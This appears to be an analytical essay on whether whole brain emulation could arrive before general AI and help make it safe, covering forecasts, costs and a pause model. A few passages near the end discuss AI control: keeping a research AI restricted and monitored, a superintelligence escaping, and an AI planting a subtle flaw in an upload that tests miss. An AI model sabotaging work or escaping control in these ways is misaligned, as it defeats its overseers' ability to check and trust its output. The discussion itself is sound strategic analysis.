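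Real tissue doesn't have that limitation. davidad suggested using brain organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in the lab. An organoid can be small and transparent enough for researchers to record activity throughout it while it is alive. They could then slice and scan it, and see whether a simulation built from the scan produces the same activity. An organoid doesn't do anything in particular, though, so matching its activity wouldn't show that the simulation had kept a memory or a skill.

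Another participant pointed out that AI could help even if people did all the hard thinking. If researchers can now ask what they are missing a few times a week, automating everything else might let them ask a few times a day. That works only if everything else is mostly computer work. Suppose one round of research takes 100 days, with 60 for growing cells and running experiments, 30 for programming and analysis, and 10 for thinking. If AI makes the programming and analysis a hundred times faster, the round still takes about 70 days.

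### Is the remaining work beyond humans?

Narrow AI already does most of the neuron tracing, helps aim the microscopes, and fits models to data. People can do the preserving, cutting and manufacturing if someone funds it. The remaining work is open-ended research: deciding which details of a brain matter, designing experiments to measure them, and noticing when something is missing.

The remaining work takes broad intelligence, but humans have that. Steven Byrnes argues that uploading is hard by citing the research on oxytocin pulses, which took about twenty years but succeeded.

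Doing the same for a whole human brain would be a huge job. Byrnes guesses that the brain has at most a few thousand distinct circuits. If there are 3,000 and each takes one team twenty years, the total is 60,000 team-years, which 2,000 teams could finish in thirty years. At $1 million per team per year, that would cost $60 billion. This estimate is very rough. It probably divides the work too neatly, since circuits affect one another, but it could also be too high, because the teams would share tools and discoveries. Either way, this looks like an expensive scientific programme, and nothing in the estimate suggests that it is beyond human intelligence.

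The slow progress so far doesn't show that brain emulation is beyond human ability either, because such a small field could fail for decades at a problem humans can solve. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 if you include related areas.

The best argument for the labour claim is that a brain may contain thousands of details that matter only in combination, so no person could hold enough of them in mind to see what was wrong. This is possible, but teams already build computer chips that nobody fully understands, by dividing up the work and testing the pieces. Brains may be much harder to divide than chips, since they evolved without pressure to keep their parts separate. Researchers will have to find out how much harder by trying.

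The AI agents of 2026 also make the labour claim harder to state. The same kinds of model write code, read papers and plan experiments, so they aren't narrow tools, but it is debatable whether they count as general AI. If an uploading project used them, that wouldn't show that it had needed general AI, though sceptics could say so. People use calculators for sums they could do by hand, and a team that can get a good research assistant for $282 will use one whether or not it has to.

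So there is currently no good evidence that the remaining work is beyond human researchers with enough money and time, although nobody has shown that they would succeed. No group has ever had complete wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same worm. A fair test would be to give a large, well-funded group all three for the same set of worms, along with every narrow AI tool it asked for. If its simulated worms still behaved wrongly after thirty years and no one could explain why, the claim that the work is too much for human researchers would look much stronger.

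## If uploading needs general AI, can it still protect people?

Human researchers might develop uploading on their own but finish too late to protect anyone. In the 2023 discussion of davidad's plan, the commenter jbash doubted that anyone would get close to running good uploads by 2040 without help from "AI entities powerful enough to render the whole strategy moot". Even if the necessary computers and knowledge of the brain existed by then, jbash expected something else to use them first and outpace the uploads.

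As a series of steps, the objection is:

1. Uploads can protect people from advanced AI only if they arrive before that AI is too powerful to control.
2. Nobody can make them that soon without very capable AI.
3. AI that capable is either already dangerous, so the uploads come too late, or safe and helpful, so people can rely on it directly and don't need uploads.
4. So uploading can't be what protects people.

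None of this depends on the labour claim. Even if humans were certain to develop uploading by 2100 without general AI, that wouldn't protect people from an AI that took over in 2035. Protection depends on whether uploading arrives before such an AI, and by how much.

### When do forecasters expect uploading?

The most elaborate forecast, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), simulated 100,000 possible histories. Emulation arrived once there was a scanner, enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model, and a computer that could run a brain at whatever level of detail turned out to matter. Among the histories in which it arrived at all, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had emulation before 2040.

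Sandberg advised taking these predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combined his own guesses, some of which now look dated. The computer arrived last in 56% of the histories, partly because the model allowed at most $1 billion for computing and assumed that computing would eventually stop getting cheaper. Hanson's main complaint about an earlier version, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, was that it had costs reach a permanent floor so soon. The spending limit looks even more dated, since xAI has raised $20 billion in a single funding round for its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The larger obstacle today is knowledge of the brain, which Sandberg called the hardest part to estimate.

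Schons's forecast, which Asimov Press published alongside the 2025 report, gives an earlier date for the first human emulation, the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Schons calls this optimistic, makes it conditional on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, and says the date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The forecast is for a generic human brain, because researchers would have to combine data from many individuals. An upload of a particular person, with their memories, would come later.

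Neuroscientists seem to expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of*, a 2025 survey, asked them by which year they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody had emulated a human brain. The median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200. The 2125 figure is imprecise because they had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Still, the median date for emulating even a roundworm was 2045.

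People who build AI expect general AI much sooner than any of this. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*). By September he was warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. According to Outlook India, he also thinks that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, is "starting to happen", though still with human involvement.

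Anthropic sells AI and was preparing to sell shares, so it is fair to discount its evidence somewhat, but there is other evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments was doubling about every three months. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, as another sign of how fast AI is advancing.

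The gap would also remain if powerful AI took twenty years instead of Amodei's two. It would then arrive in 2046, still slightly before Schons's optimistic date for a generic brain and 79 years before the neuroscientists' median.

AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* notes that Hanson, as of 2024, still expected emulations before any other cheap general AI. That view is hard to defend now, though it made sense for someone who thought general AI might take more than a century. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes accepts that emulation could come first in principle, but only with perfect secrecy and unlimited time.

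The first half of the timing claim, that humans could achieve uploading without general AI, is plausible but unproven. The second half, that general AI will arrive first, is very probably true, partly because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. If the budgets had been reversed for the past thirty years, the order might have been different, but it is too late to reverse them now.

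### How long would it take with general AI?

If general AI comes first, uploading could still follow quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, works out what would remain if AI could do all the thinking, programming and proofreading almost for free. Three physical jobs would still take time:

- **Learning how neurons respond and change (3 to 12 months).** Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. Researchers would want at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them.
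- **Testing on mice (2 to 4 months).** They would scan a mouse brain, run it, and compare its behaviour with the living animal's. Each failure would cost weeks or months.
- **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** This includes preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the wiring.

Most of these steps have to happen in order, because testing a mouse emulation is pointless without a good model of neurons, and nobody should cut up a person's brain before the mouse emulation works. The three ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's best case is about six months, if simulations can replace most of the experiments, everything works the first time, and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. Its more realistic estimate is over a year.

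Even a year looks optimistic. By the memo's figures, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000. Factories now make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind each year. They would have to expand enormously while research on neurons was still under way, before anyone knew for certain which molecules the microscopes had to detect. The memo also acknowledges that long-term behaviour is especially hard to check, and that a cautious team might want to try monkeys before people.

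Amodei expects a longer delay. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. He calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but says that technological and social obstacles probably put it outside even that window.

The two estimates may differ mostly in how far away they assume uploading was to begin with. Amodei's figure of a century of progress in five to ten years means working 10 to 20 times as fast as usual. At that speed, the neuroscientists' wait until 2125 would shrink to between five and ten years, and Schons's wait until the late 2040s would shrink to one or two. This calculation is crude because Amodei's figure is a guess about biology as a whole, and Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of steps that each depend on the one before. But it suggests that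 people would have to live alongside general AI for at least a year, and quite possibly ten, before anyone was uploaded.

### Would an upload be worth running?

Even if uploads arrived in time, using them as fast, trustworthy researchers would be expensive. The memo's central estimate is that one upload would occupy 20,000 AI chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent, and that it could run at up to about five times human speed. An hour's worth of human work would therefore cost $40,000 from an upload running at human speed, or about $8,000 from one running at top speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the upload would be 40 to 200 times as expensive as hiring someone like the person it copied.

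An uncompressed upload might cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour, which would make its work 75 to 625 times as expensive as a person's.

AI is cheaper than either. A leading model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an upload would need several hours and cost roughly a million times as much. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage if its document is worse. But the 20,000 chips needed for the upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model at once, or about 200 if future models are much larger. To be worth the money, the upload would have to do something that hundreds of AI systems and the living person could not do together.

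Cheaper chips won't close the gap with AI, because they make AI cheaper too. A more promising idea is to distil the upload, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate it. The memo includes a guess that this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. But researchers might have to run the original upload for years to produce training data that captures how a person's beliefs change over years, and the upload would presumably have to live through those years. The smaller network might also be another diary model.

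At $40,000 an hour, running one upload would cost about $350 million a year, which is small compared with what companies spend on AI. A government might pay that for a person it trusted completely to watch over its AI systems. But that person could do the same job alive for a salary, and scanning would kill them. If the copy then turned out to be "effectively drunk or insane", which the memo treats as a serious possibility, the project would have lost one of the people it most needed. Using volunteers who were already dying would avoid that loss, though they may not have the expertise the job requires.

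Uploads couldn't shelter many people during the dangerous period either. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million such chips by the end of 2026. Together they could run about 2,000 people, and 1% of the chips could run 20.

### AI that is strong enough to help but safe enough to use

The costs support the claim that AI good enough to produce uploads would make them unnecessary. However, an AI system could excel at neuroscience and still be unable to take over the world, or unwilling to try. It could design experiments on neurons in a dish without unrestricted internet access. People could keep it in a restricted system, monitor it with other software, and have human technicians do all the physical work.

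They might also have good reasons to trust it with uploading but not with protecting them directly. Researchers can check much of the work on uploading. If an AI proposes a rule for how a synapse strengthens, they can test it by stimulating some synapses. But if it proposes a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, they may only find out that the plan was wrong when the superintelligence escapes. So it could be reasonable to use AI for the biology and leave the judgment to people, including uploaded ones.

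This is a fair answer to the idea that AI must be either too dangerous to use or safe enough to replace uploads. It is weaker at the end of the process, because an AI could deliberately build a subtle flaw into the finished upload that every test might miss for months.

The AI also has to stay helpful and controllable throughout the year or more that uploading takes. If the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, it would rise sixteenfold in a year. A careful laboratory could refuse to use the newer models, but another company could still build dangerous ones. So this reply works only if someone holds AI back until the uploading project finishes.

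### Could a pause give uploading enough time?

A pause on AI development would do that, if it lasted. The memo treats this as the best case for investing in emulation, and includes a small calculation of how much finishing sooner would help.

Suppose a pause collapses at a constant rate of *h* per month, so that its average length is 1/*h* months, and uploading takes *T* months. The chance that the pause lasts long enough is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. Now suppose that earlier research lets the project finish *D* months sooner. This makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed in those last *D* months. To do so, it must first survive almost until the uploads are ready, which has a probability of about e^(−hT), and then collapse within a short window, which has a probability of about *D* × *h*. The value of finishing sooner is therefore about

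D · h · e^(−hT)

If the pause is very stable, *h* is tiny and the extra speed hardly matters, because the uploads would have arrived in time anyway. If the pause is very unstable, it will probably collapse long before the uploads are ready. The extra speed is most valuable when *h* = 1/*T*, which means the average pause lasts exactly as long as uploading takes. Its value is then *D*/(e*T*).

The memo sets *T* at 12 months and *D* at 0.3 months (about nine days), its estimate of the time that $100 million of research before general AI would save. That saving could add at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The table shows how the result changes with the stability of the pause.

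| Average length of the pause | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The 0.9% is only the benefit of a nine-day head start. It is an argument against spending $100 million on emulation now, but it is weak evidence about whether a pause would give uploading enough time. The middle column shows the chance of that, which is high for a stable pause.

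The result depends most on the nine days. The memo argues that AI would quickly redo most of humans' earlier work. On its estimates, everything the field achieves would save half a month if general AI is three years away, and two months if it is ten years away. The savings are small because, according to the memo, working out how neurons change "requires near-AGI capabilities". This is close to the labour claim, and there is no good evidence for it.

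A larger programme might save much more. Suppose it had already worked out most of the rules for neurons, so that uploading took six months instead of twelve. If the pause had a 50% chance of collapsing in any six-month period, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 25% to 50%. Nobody knows whether a programme could save six months, but a serious attempt would cost far more than $100 million.

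The twelve-month figure also matters, and it applies only if general AI already exists and the pause allows people to use it for brain research. A pause that stopped AI where it is now would leave human researchers with today's tools. If they needed 20 years, and pauses lasted 10 years on average, the chance of finishing in time would be about 14%.

The calculation also simplifies by assuming a constant rate of collapse. A real pause might be most likely to collapse in its first weeks or after an election, and less likely as governments got used to enforcing it. The calculation also counts success as soon as the first upload is running. If the uploads were supposed to spend two years solving alignment, the pause would have to last those two years too.

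To estimate the overall benefit, the memo lowers the 0.9% to 0.3%, because a pause would probably not be exactly the best length. It then gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a pause. It also assumes that having uploads in that situation would lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these figures imply that $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million.

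According to the memo, this is probably not cost-effective. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, three in a million is an expected 24,000 lives saved, at around $4,000 each, which sounds reasonable. Every number in the calculation is a guess, and changing two of them by a factor of three would make the investment look either excellent or pointless.

The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026 fall well short of what uploading would need. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants slower progress but opposes a general pause. Over four generations of models, 90-day waits could add up to about a year, but each generation would still be more capable than the last.

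thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these proposals as a minimum, so stricter laws could follow. But the politics looked difficult in September. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". A pause that either country expected the other to break would probably not last long enough for uploading.

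Jbash raised a different objection, that a world able to carry out the uploads' advice wouldn't need it. If governments could agree never to build strong general AI, and could enforce that agreement, they would have a perfectly effective safety strategy without any uploads.

That goes too far, because governments might manage a pause for five years but not for fifty. Uploading would then be one way to use those five years. It would have to compete with others, such as alignment research by living people, who could start on the first day.

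### Could people upload after the danger has passed?

Someone who wants to live for a very long time may not care whether uploads help to control AI, or how the price of an upload's work compares with a chatbot's. For that person, uploading could be worth having even in 2060 or 2100. Such later uses are intentionally outside the memo's scope.

People who expect to die before then could have their brains preserved. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for the field, lists emulation as one way to bring them back. It adds that a detailed brain map could instead guide repairs to the original tissue. A scan might therefore help even people who think a copy would be somebody else, as long as scanning doesn't destroy that tissue.

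Waiting has technical advantages. A person who waits benefits from what researchers learned from their mistakes on mice, monkeys and earlier volunteers. Prices should fall too. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an upload that costs $40,000 an hour to run today would cost about $39 an hour in 20 years and a little over $1 in 30, when ordinary people could begin to afford it.

Preservation mainly protects people from dying of something else while they wait. A preserved brain can't defend itself, and it depends on an organisation staying in business and on society still wanting to revive people decades later. An AI that had killed everyone else would have no obvious reason to revive the preserved.
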